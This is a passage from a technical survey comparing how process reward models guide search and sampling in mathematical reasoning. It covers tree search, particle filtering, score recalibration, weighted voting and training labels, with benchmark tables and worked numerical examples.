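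Differences between GenPRM scores above 0.9 may carry some information. When Miyamoto and colleagues made budget-guided MCTS stop at the first answer that scored above 0.9, its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 fell from 46.5% to 39.6%. If the search continues, a later answer can replace that one only by scoring at least as high, and the later choices were right more often. Tie-breaking could also explain the result. If many finished nodes tie for the top score and most of them are correct, a random pick among them works like a vote.

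### Tree search against best-of-N

Cinquin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tree search with best-of-N, using the same 23 problem sets and two Qwen models as in their correlation measurements.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7 |
| Beam search, four partial solutions | 71.8–71.9 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4 |
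| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |
| MCTS | 71.2 |
| Adaptive sampling at each step | 70.5–71.4 |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1 |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. Greedy search, adaptive sampling and best-first search were significantly worse than best-of-8, while beam search and MCTS were not.

Cinquin and colleagues argue that unreliable scores for unfinished solutions hurt tree search, whereas best-of-N uses only scores for complete ones. The results across tree searches support this argument. Their version of MCTS, which continues from each new node to a final answer and averages only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank of any tree search. Greedy search follows intermediate scores most closely, and more than tripling its candidates per step didn't improve it.

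The adaptive method was their own proposal. At each step it keeps sampling candidates until the expected improvement over the best score so far, m, is less than a fixed cost c:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0, f - m)\bigr] < c,$$

where f is the score of the next candidate. Saturated scores would disable this rule. Since f can't exceed 1, the expected improvement is at most 1 − m, so with a cost of 0.05 the search stops as soon as one candidate scores above 0.95. If nearly every candidate does, the method takes the first one it sees and becomes ordinary sampling.

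Best-first search solved fewer than half of the problems, even though it can abandon a bad branch at any time. It always extends the highest-scoring unexpanded node, wherever that node is in the tree. A likely reason for the low solve rate is that the search keeps returning to the top of the tree when early steps score higher than later ones. Cinquin and colleagues report that it reached fewer finished solutions than the other methods.

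The study covers one pairing of language model and reward model. It also never changed the scores, so it can't show whether a better reward model would have put tree search ahead.

### Keeping particle filtering from collapsing

If a reward model is overconfident about early steps, giving its scores less influence at the start can limit the damage. Giannone does this with entropic annealing. During the first half of a search, the program raises the softmax temperature to make the weights more equal whenever the normalised effective sample size is 0.5 or lower. The correction fades as the search goes on.

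Suppose four particles have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Systematic resampling gives the leading particle three or four of the four places. Doubling the temperature changes the weights to about 0.74, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.08, so the leading particle gets two or three places and at least one other particle survives.

Giannone also tested look-ahead modulation. Before resampling, the language model writes one more step for each particle, and the reward model scores it. The program multiplies the particle's weight by that score, then discards the extra step.

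The table shows AIME accuracy in percent, averaged over searches with 2 to 32 particles and five runs.

| Language model and year | Particle filtering | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
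| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Annealing helped in six of eight cases, and look-ahead added a little more in all four cases where Giannone tried it. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. On a sample of 128 MATH500 problems, annealing raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 60% to 66%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's by only about one point.

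The results don't all support Giannone's claim that annealing helps most with few particles. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with annealing at two and four particles and better at 16 and 32. With 32 particles, the annealed search also took longer for this model, averaging 272 seconds per problem, compared with 198 for ordinary particle filtering and 117 for best-of-N.

Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose with the effective sample size, which Giannone takes as evidence that diversity helps. Easy problems could also produce this correlation without any benefit from diversity, because most particles are sound and score alike, so their weights are nearly equal and the answer is usually right. The annealing experiments are better evidence because they change the weights directly.

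Annealing can't separate particles with tied scores. When every particle has the same score, the effective sample size is already at its maximum, so the correction never activates. A higher temperature also never changes the order of the weights. Look-ahead can separate tied particles, but only if their next steps get different scores.

### Rechecking uncertain scores

A search could also spend extra effort where the reward model seems unsure. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, measure uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They run the reward model several times on the same partial solution, each time with a different random part of its network switched off, and record the mean and variance of the scores. In one of their examples, a wrong step scored higher than a correct one (0.85 against 0.76) but also had a much higher variance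 (0.032 against 0.001).

Their search works as follows:

1. Score each candidate seven times.
2. Label a candidate uncertain if its scores vary by more than a set threshold.
3. Rescore an uncertain candidate if its mean plus an optimism bonus comes within 0.04 of the best mean among the other candidates.
4. Divide the continuations among all candidates according to their mean scores, as REBASE does.

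At the fifth step of a solution, the bonus is about 0.20, so an uncertain candidate gets more passes if its mean is within about 0.24 of the leader's. In a second version, a small controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search.

Song and colleagues tested 15 pairings of language model and reward model, with 4 to 256 candidate solutions and roughly equal computing time for each method. On MATH-500, REBASE averaged 65.7%, the fixed rules 70.6% and the learned controller 72.4%. On AIME 2024, REBASE averaged 12.2%, the fixed rules 15.9% and the learned controller 17.4%.

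They also removed the uncertainty estimates and used a single score for each candidate. In the three pairings they tested, the accuracy of the fixed rules on MATH-500 fell by 2.1 to 6.8 points. But this change also removes the averaging. A mean of seven or more passes may rank candidates better than a single pass, so some of the gain may come from better scores instead of better search.

Saturated scores could also make this method underestimate uncertainty. Suppose dropout shifts a reward model's logit up and down by 1. Around a logit of 0, the score moves between 0.27 and 0.73, but around a logit of 7 it moves only between 0.9975 and 0.9997. In the second case the score's variance is almost zero, so the search treats the score as certain.

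*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes another method of the same name, in which a separate model learns to predict when a process reward model is unreliable and the search adds branches at those points. The method only matched beam search on instruction-tuned language models. It did worse than beam search on models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and the deficit grew with more compute. The uncertainty model had worked well on held-out data similar to its training data, but the search reached partial solutions unlike that data, where the uncertainty model became unreliable too.

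The two results don't directly contradict each other. Song and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, and their search responds to uncertainty mainly by scoring again, not by branching more.

### Penalising near-duplicates

Selecting the highest score favours candidates that the reward model overrates, and this gets worse with more candidates. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse the effect in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* by treating part of each score as random error. Suppose that, without this error, a sound partial solution would score two standard deviations of the error above an unsound one. A single unsound competitor will outrank it 8% of the time, but at least one of 15 will do so about 40% of the time.

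Errors also accumulate over steps. If greedy search has a 2% chance of dropping its last sound candidate at each step, it has a 45% chance of dropping it within 30 steps.

Joo and Klabjan change which partial solutions beam search keeps. They choose the set S, of a fixed size, that maximises

$$J(S)=\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}.$$

Here s_i is the score of candidate i, and K_ij measures the similarity of candidates i and j from 0 to 1, based on the reward model's internal representation of their text. B sets the strength of the penalty. The rationale for the penalty is that the reward model probably makes similar errors on similar solutions. If two candidates are identical, an error in one score is repeated in the other, so keeping both gives no protection against that error.

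Suppose beam search must keep two of three candidates, which score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90. The top two are near-copies with a similarity of 1, and the third is unrelated to both. With B = 0.3, the near-copies are worth 1.89 − 0.60 = 1.29 together, while the first and third are worth 1.85 − 0.42 = 1.43. Ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies, but the new rule keeps the first and third.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small language models, four benchmarks, two search sizes and a Skywork reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rule beat ordinary reward-guided beam search in 13 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. It matched or beat best-of-N in all 16. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 16 candidates, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.4% for beam search, 75.2% for best-of-N and 76.8% for the rule. The rule added negligible computation.

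Unlike a change of temperature, this rule can break ties between candidates, because it also uses their text. But it ranks candidates higher for differing from the rest of the set, which doesn't make them better. Saturation may also weaken the penalty, because Joo and Klabjan set B from how much the scores vary within each partial solution. If every step scores exactly 1, B is zero and the rule becomes ordinary beam search.

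### Three faults that the experiments do not separate

None of these experiments separates the effect of coarse scores from those of overestimation or misordering. Miyamoto and colleagues used near-binary scores in all their mathematics runs and never repeated those runs with finer scores. Cinquin and colleagues found weak intermediate scores, which could be coarse, wrongly ordered or both. Giannone targets overconfidence, but annealing reduces every difference between weights, whether or not it reflects a real difference in quality.

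Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the reward model's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced beam search's accuracy by 12.7% and the diversity rule's by 1.4%. Because independent noise shuffles candidates and breaks ties at random, this tests how well each method tolerates misordering.

A direct test would take a reward model that ranks partial solutions well and alter its scores in one way at a time. Rounding the scores to two values would make them coarse. Applying an increasing function that raises every score would make them too high but keep their order. Swapping scores between some candidates would misorder them without changing the overall distribution. Running the same searches with each version would show which fault harms the results most and which search method it affects least.

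### Can search make up for poor scores?

Joo and Klabjan argue that search methods should tolerate inaccurate scores rather than rely on improving the reward model. Improving the model during a search adds computation, and it must be done on unfamiliar solutions, where the training signal is weakest. Even a better reward model will make some errors, and a search that always chooses the highest-scoring solution will tend to select those whose scores are too high. The gains from annealing and the diversity rule support this argument because neither required retraining.

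If two partial solutions have the same score, the choice made by any search rule that uses only scores can't depend on which solution is better. Giannone concedes that annealing can reduce overconfidence but can't correct a signal that is consistently wrong. Miyamoto and colleagues expect that a reward model better able to distinguish partial progress would improve their search further.

A tolerant search can still gain by postponing the choice until more information is available. Suppose two tied partial solutions have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Keeping one at random gives a 55% chance of a correct answer. If the search instead completes both independently, at about twice the cost, exactly one answer is correct 62% of the time and both are correct 24% of the time. The overall chance of submitting a correct answer is then

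$$0.24 + 0.62\,a,$$

where a is the probability that the reward model picks the right answer when only one is correct. A perfect final choice gives 86%, and a reliability of 0.8 gives 74%. If the finished solutions tie as well, a is 0.5 and the result is 55% again, at twice the cost.

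## Experiments that recalibrate an existing reward model

Researchers can also correct a trained reward model's scores without changing the search. They use rollouts to measure the success rates of many partial solutions, then fit a correction that moves the scores closer to those rates. Park and colleagues compared four such corrections on process reward models. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning use only the old score, while quantile regression also uses the text of the solution.

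### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. The reward model computes one logit for "good" and one for "bad", and the correction divides both by T before turning them into a score:

$$r_T = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{bad}})/T\bigr)}.$$

The researchers pick the T that gives the lowest calibration error on the labelled data. Values above 1 pull every score towards 0.5. A score of 0.99, for example, becomes 0.91 with T = 2 and 0.76 with T = 4, but no temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. This limitation is serious on AIME, where the six language models in the experiments solved between 0.4% and 14% of problems in a single attempt, and many partial solutions have a success probability far below 0.5.

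Isotonic regression can correct scores with any non-decreasing step function. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into equal bins and replaces each score with the success rate measured in its bin. Both methods give equal scores the same corrected value, even when the problems come from different datasets. Suppose partial solutions that score 0.99 succeed 80% of the time on MATH problems and 10% of the time on AIME problems. A correction fitted to MATH would turn 0.99 into 0.8 on both.

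Park and colleagues found that all three methods often helped with weak language models such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the reward model overestimated almost everywhere. But after calibration on MATH problems, the methods typically failed on AIME. The researchers conclude that rescaling works only when all the errors are in the same direction.

None of the three methods can separate tied candidates. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two candidates, because a lower bin may have a higher success rate than the one above it. With ten bins, it gives the same value to every score between 0.9 and 1, which is where a near-binary reward model scores its best candidates.

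### Quantile regression

The method that Park and colleagues propose fine-tunes the reward model itself:

1. Take 500 problems from the MATH training set and have the language model write eight solutions to each.
2. Cut every solution after each step to get a set of partial solutions, or prefixes.
3. Have the same language model write eight rollouts from each prefix. The share that reach the correct answer is the training target.
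4. Replace the reward model's output layer with one that has three outputs between 0 and 1. These predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate.
5. Fine-tune the reward model on the targets.

If each solution has 20 steps, this takes about 640,000 rollouts. Another language model needs its own set, because its success probabilities differ.

The new output layer starts with weights that make all three outputs equal the old score. Training then changes the output layer and adds small updates to some attention weights in every fourth layer. The original weights stay available, so a program can obtain the old and new scores together with little extra computation.

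For a target p̃ and predictions r_n at quantile levels β_n, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\Bigl[\beta_n\max(0,\,\tilde p-r_n)+(1-\beta_n)\max(0,\,r_n-\tilde p)\Bigr].$$

At the 10% level, before the division by 3, the loss is 0.09 for a prediction that is 0.1 too high and 0.01 for one that is 0.1 too low. The average loss is therefore lowest for a cautious prediction that the measured success rate falls below only about 10% of the time. Park and colleagues wanted such a lower bound because they use the score to decide how many solutions to sample. An average would be too high for many partial solutions, which would then get too few samples.

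The table shows the Brier score for the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after quantile regression, using the 50% output. The Brier score here compares each reward-model score with the success rate from rollouts. The two R1 models are Llama and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Language model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
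|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

ECE also fell in every case, with the largest drop, from 0.51 to 0.07, for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. But a variant of ECE that gives every bin equal weight rose slightly for two language models on MATH500.

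The improvement on AIME comes partly from the reward model learning that success is rare. Llama-3.2-1B solves about 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a reward model that always predicted 0 would have a Brier score of about 0.004 or less. The corrected score of 0.003 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the reward model can distinguish better partial solutions from worse ones.

Quantile regression can separate tied candidates and reverse the order of others, because the fine-tuned network takes the solution as input. Park and colleagues did not test whether the new order is better. They ranked candidates by the original scores in their best-of-N experiments, since ranking alone doesn't need calibration.

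Their results with another reward model, ReasonEval-7B, show that a better-calibrated model can be worse at ranking solutions. Before any correction, ReasonEval's scores were fairly well calibrated, while the Qwen reward model's were not. But when each picked the best of 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, the Qwen model's choices were correct 82.4% of the time and ReasonEval's only 53.0%, below the 67.3% for a single attempt.

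### Deciding how many solutions to sample

Park and colleagues use the corrected scores for instance-adaptive scaling, which draws more samples for harder problems. If each solution is correct with probability p, all N independent solutions fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For at least one to be correct with probability C, this must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

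rounded up. With C = 0.95 and a score of 0.9, the formula gives 1.3, so the system draws two samples. If the true success probability is 0.3, it needs nine, and two samples would include a correct solution only 51% of the time. The formula also covers only whether a correct solution is present. The reward model still has to find it.

In the best-of-N experiments, the reward model scored the problem before the language model had written anything. The system then drew between 1 and 64 solutions, with C = 0.99 and the 10% quantile as p, and submitted the one with the highest original score. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent:

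| Language model | One attempt | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Average samples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 22 |
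| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 20 |

With the original scores, the system drew about one sample per problem for every language model, because the rule draws only one when the score is above 0.99. With the corrected scores, it kept most of the accuracy of best-of-64 while drawing 23% to 64% as many samples. A smaller fixed number of samples would also give some of this saving, but the rule drew about four times as many samples for the hardest MATH500 problems as for the easiest.

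On AIME, the adaptive budget saved at most 9% of the samples. Accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% for R1-Qwen-7B and rose from 11.7% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and such small changes in budget can't explain differences this large. The adaptive figures are averages over 100 trials, while the fixed-budget figures appear to come from one set of 64 solutions to each of 60 problems.

The rule may save so little on hard problems because it relies on eight rollouts per prefix. When the success probability is below 0.25, there is at least a 10% chance that all eight rollouts fail, so the 10% quantile of the measured rate is exactly 0. A perfectly trained model would output 0 for all such problems, and the system would draw 64 samples for each, although 17 are enough at a probability of 0.25. Ranking by this output would also tie every candidate with a success probability below 0.25.

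Park and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of beam search. One varies how many continuations each partial solution gets, and the other varies how many partial solutions survive. With R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, the first version solved 85.4% of problems, compared with 70.2% for ordinary beam search, and used 40% of the budget. All these runs used the recalibrated reward model, so the comparison shows the effect of the adaptive rule, not of the recalibration.

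Surprisingly, a smaller search did much better. Selecting from fewer candidates may have reduced the influence of the reward model's errors, the effect Joo and Klabjan describe. The results with ReasonEval fit this explanation. Using its scores, R1-Llama-8B solved 35% of the first 100 MATH500 problems with ordinary beam search and 83% with the adaptive version. Each search ran only once.

### Conditional optimal transport

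Quantile regression predicts each quantile with a separate output, so the outputs can be inconsistent. For example, it may put the 10% quantile at 0.40 and the 50% quantile at 0.35, although the 10% quantile can't be higher than the 50% quantile. A model trained only on the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles also can't predict the 20% quantile without retraining.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport is the problem of rearranging one probability distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of a single number, the solution is to match them quantile by quantile, so the map also gives the quantiles of the target. Here the target is the distribution of success rates for partial solutions like the one being scored.

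The method learns a function g(x, h), where x is the quantity to be mapped and h is the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the partial solution inside the network. The design of the network makes g convex in x, and the map is its slope:

$$T(x,h)=\frac{\partial g(x,h)}{\partial x}.$$

The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the success rate can't fall as the quantile rises. This is guaranteed only for a fixed hidden state. Two candidates with equal scores usually have different hidden states, so the correction can give them different scores. It can also reverse the order of candidates.

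Ma and colleagues fitted the map to rollout data for 500 MATH problems. For the Qwen reward model, this lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for their version of quantile regression. AIME is the better test because the MATH500 figures include problems used for fitting.

These results don't show that optimal transport beats the original quantile regression method. Ma and colleagues trained only a linear layer on fixed hidden states, while Park and colleagues also adjusted the network that produces those states. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues reported a corrected Brier score of 0.29 with optimal transport and 0.30 with their simpler quantile regression, while Park and colleagues reported 0.07 with the original method. The uncorrected scores also differ (0.72 and 0.41), so the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

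Ma and colleagues warn that calibration "inherits the ranking quality of the base PRM" and that their method can't recover useful estimates from an unreliable signal. This must be right in principle, since the correction can use only what the score and hidden state contain, but the experiments fit it less well. With Math-Shepherd as the reward model, the correction raised the Brier score on AIME by an average of 52%, although Math-Shepherd had picked solutions fairly well in the best-of-64 experiments of Park and colleagues. With ReasonEval, which had picked badly in those experiments, the correction lowered the Brier score by an average of 44%. A simpler explanation is that Math-Shepherd's scores on AIME were less wrong to begin with, so a correction learned on easier problems could more easily make them worse.

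For adaptive sampling, the method averages over the whole predicted distribution. Suppose a problem's success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the formula with C = 0.95 gives five samples. But if the true value is 0.1, five samples will usually all fail. Averaging the chance of failure over both cases gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^N+0.9^N)\le 0.05,$$

which requires 22 samples.

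Ma and colleagues varied C from 0.5 to 0.999 and recorded accuracy and the number of samples. With the original scores, changing C hardly affected the number of samples, because nearly all the scores lay in the same narrow range. With the corrected scores, it produced a much wider range of sample budgets, and two of the language models came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with about 10% of the maximum of 64 samples. As in the earlier work, the submitted solution was chosen using the original scores. The experiments therefore measured calibration and samples saved, but did not test whether the corrected scores rank candidates better. They did not include beam search or any other tree search.

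### Reward-model error and a change of language model

A reward model trained on one language model's rollouts may be wrong about another even if it learned its training data perfectly. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this from ordinary prediction error. If r is the score, q₁ the success probability for the language model that produced the training rollouts, and q₂ the success probability for the one now in use, then

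$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

For example, a partial solution might score 0.85 when the first language model would succeed 70% of the time and the second 40%. The score is then 0.45 too high for the second model, with 0.15 due to the reward model's own error and 0.30 due to the change of language model.

Their method, BayesianPRM, handles the two parts in separate stages. It trains 20 output heads on a shared network, each of which gives its own score. A second small network then learns from held-out rollouts which heads to trust for a given partial solution. Finally, the method shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. If a_m is the trust in head m and r_m is its score, the new weight is proportional to

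$$a_m\exp(-r_m/0.05).$$

If three equally trusted heads give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the plain average is 0.77 but the final score is 0.60. If all the heads give 0.99, the final score is also 0.99.

The last stage doesn't use any information about the current language model. It lowers a score only when the heads disagree, so it can't correct an overestimate that they all share. BayesianPRM does more than recalibrate, because its first stage trains a new reward model. Like quantile regression, it takes the solution as input and can both break ties and change the order of solutions.

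Qiao and colleagues tested it on questions that include images, with InternVL3-8B writing the solutions. One experiment compared it with the earlier corrections. They trained a standard process reward model on 80% of the data and fitted each correction to the other 20%, and BayesianPRM used the same split for its two training stages. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with accuracy in percent:

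| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy | Adaptive sampling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.297 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.280 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.0 | 55.5 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.123 | 0.126 | 56.8 | 56.1 |

The corrected scores are also used to choose the solution here, so the best-of-16 column tests ranking. Quantile regression did 1.5 points better than temperature scaling, which suggests that a correction that takes the text as input can improve the ranking. But quantile regression also trains the network on another 20% of the labelled data, and this alone could improve the ranking. The table has no row for the uncorrected reward model. Temperature scaling is an imperfect substitute because these experiments rank solutions by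 their average step scores, and temperature can change the order of those averages.

Accuracy improved much less than calibration. BayesianPRM's Brier score was less than half that of temperature scaling, while its best-of-16 accuracy was 2.3 points higher. Across three training runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on a single benchmark was typically 0.3 to 1.2 points.

Qiao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, in a setting where the standard reward model had more training data and reached 55.0%. The full method reached 56.5%, compared with 55.4% for a plain average of the 20 heads and 55.7% for BetaPRM, the model from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) that predicts a reliability along with each score. Removing the trust network lowered the full method's result by 0.6 points, and removing the shift towards lower scores lowered it by 0.8. For adaptive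 sampling, they report accuracy but not the number of samples, so the results don't show how much computation it saved.

### Calibrated weighted voting

Solutions that tie on score may still differ in how many others agree with them. A weighted vote uses this by adding up the weights of all solutions that give the same final answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights under simplifying assumptions, including that solutions are independent and all wrong answers equally likely. A solution with score r should get the weight

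$$w=\log\frac{P(r\mid\text{correct})}{P(r\mid\text{wrong})}+\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q},$$

where q is the chance that the language model's solution is correct and m is the number of different answers. The first term is positive for scores that are more common among correct solutions and negative for those more common among wrong ones.

Suppose a reward model scores 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones 0.99, and gives all others 0.01. Ten solutions to the fraction problem give four different answers:

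| Answer | Solutions at 0.99 | Solutions at 0.01 | Majority vote | Vote weighted by score | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.97 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.99 | 1.6 |
| 14/11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −1.8 |

With q = 0.3, each high-scoring solution has a weight of about 1.76 and each low-scoring one about −1.83. A majority vote and a vote weighted by the raw scores both choose 7, and best-of-N must choose among six tied solutions. The calibrated vote chooses 14 because the two low-scoring solutions lower the total for 7. It cannot separate two equally scored solutions to the same answer, but choosing an answer does not require this.

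Kuang and colleagues estimated the weights from a small set of problems with known answers. Their best version usually replaced the full formula with

$$w=\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log\frac{b}{1-b},$$

where b is the score below which a solution counts against its answer. They chose b separately for each of 35 pairs of language model and reward model. On average, the calibrated vote matched a vote weighted by raw scores with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500.

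The benefit depended on the reward model. With 32 solutions per problem, accuracy averaged over five language models was:

| Reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Vote weighted by score | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 55.8 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.8 | 60.8 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 55.8 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |

Saturated scores are a risk for this version. With b = 0.5, a solution that scores 0.9999 has a weight of 9.21, slightly more than the combined weight of two solutions that score 0.99. The result may depend on differences between scores near 1 that are mostly noise.

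The best weights also varied between problems. When Kuang and colleagues used the true answers to fit weights for each problem, accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose to 65.8%. They tried to train a model to predict those weights without the answers, but it did not generalise.

### Recalibrated scores in an unchanged tree search

None of these studies ran the same tree search twice, once with the original scores and once with recalibrated ones, and no other published work appears to have done so. The table shows what each correction can do and what the experiments measured:

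| Correction | Separates tied candidates? | Can reverse their order? | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | No | Calibration, best-of-N |
| Isotonic regression | No, and can add ties | No | Calibration, best-of-N |
| Histogram binning | No, and adds ties | Yes | Calibration, best-of-N |
| Quantile regression | Yes | Yes | Calibration, samples saved, best-of-N, beam search without an uncorrected comparison |
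| Conditional optimal transport | Yes | Yes | Calibration, samples saved, best-of-N ranked by the original scores |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | Yes | Calibration, best-of-N |
| Calibrated weighted voting | Only if their answers differ | Yes, between answers | Voting accuracy, samples saved |

Running time may be one reason for the gap. One beam search over 500 problems took Park and colleagues about ten hours, so they applied the selection only at every fifth step.

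Other studies also change the search or leave the reward model unchanged. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, trained a model that predicts its own uncertainty and combined it with a selection rule that samples from those predictions. With 16 samples on GSM8K, the search found at least one correct solution for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% for a conventional search. Because both the model and the rule changed, the result doesn't isolate the effect of better scores. Song and colleagues kept their reward model fixed and changed only how the search uses it. Cinquin and colleagues ran beam search and MCTS with the same Qwen reward model that Park and colleagues had recalibrated, but used only its original scores.

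The search formulas imply that temperature scaling would not change the choices of a beam search that ranks by the latest step's score. It would change the choices of MCTS, which depend on the size of the differences between average scores. With T = 3, scores of 0.99 and 0.97 become 0.82 and 0.76, which triples the gap. If all the nodes in two branches have these scores and the branches' priors stay equal, the PUCT rule with c = √2 would divide 100 nodes about 64 to 36 instead of 55 to 45.

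In particle filtering with weights based on odds, dividing the log-odds by 3 would take the cube root of every ratio of weights. A particle scored 0.999 would then be only 4.8 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.9, instead of 111 times. The same correction would therefore make particle filtering less selective and MCTS more selective. Tied candidates would remain tied in both.

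## Experiments that retrain the reward model to make finer distinctions

Researchers can also train a reward model with different labels, a different loss function or a different number of candidates per input. Any of these changes could help it rank good candidates more finely, but several of the experiments measured something else, such as how well it finds wrong steps.

### Hard and soft labels

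Hard labels hide differences between promising steps, because a step is labeled 1 if even one rollout from it succeeds. Suppose two continuations of the same partial solution succeed 75% and 50% of the time, and each gets eight rollouts. Their hard labels will be identical 99.6% of the time, while their soft labels will be in the right order 79% of the time, tied 12% and in the wrong order 9%. Soft labels therefore preserve the difference that a search relies on, but they are noisy, and a reward model can average out the noise only if it is trained on enough similar steps.

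*Math-Shepherd* made an early comparison of hard and soft labels, using 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K solutions. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but they became less accurate with more rollouts, probably because more wrong steps got a 1 when a rollout happened to recover from the error. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Yet reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well as verifiers.

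Training on hard labels didn't make every score binary. In one example, the *Math-Shepherd* model, which was trained this way, gave four steps of a correct solution 0.99, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.93, and four steps of a wrong one 0.99, 0.53, 0.38 and 0.38.

The Qwen team at Alibaba argued against soft labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They first trained reward models on solutions to about 500,000 problems, with eight rollouts per step, and compared them with a model trained on human labels. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy on seven benchmarks and the F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. This F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

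| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Error detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, from rollouts | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| Soft, from rollouts | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |

A majority vote reached 66.2%, so none of the three reward models beat simply counting answers.

The team then generated 3 million training examples and kept the 1.5 million for which a language-model judge agreed with the rollouts about where the first error was. Hard and soft labels performed similarly on the full set, but hard labels were clearly better at both tasks on the filtered set. The team also tried stricter hard labels that required a higher share of successful rollouts, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

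The Qwen team argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so giving a correct step a soft label below 1 blurs the distinction. They add that eight rollouts give a crude estimate. Their first argument suits error detection better than search, where two correct steps can leave the language model with very different chances of success.

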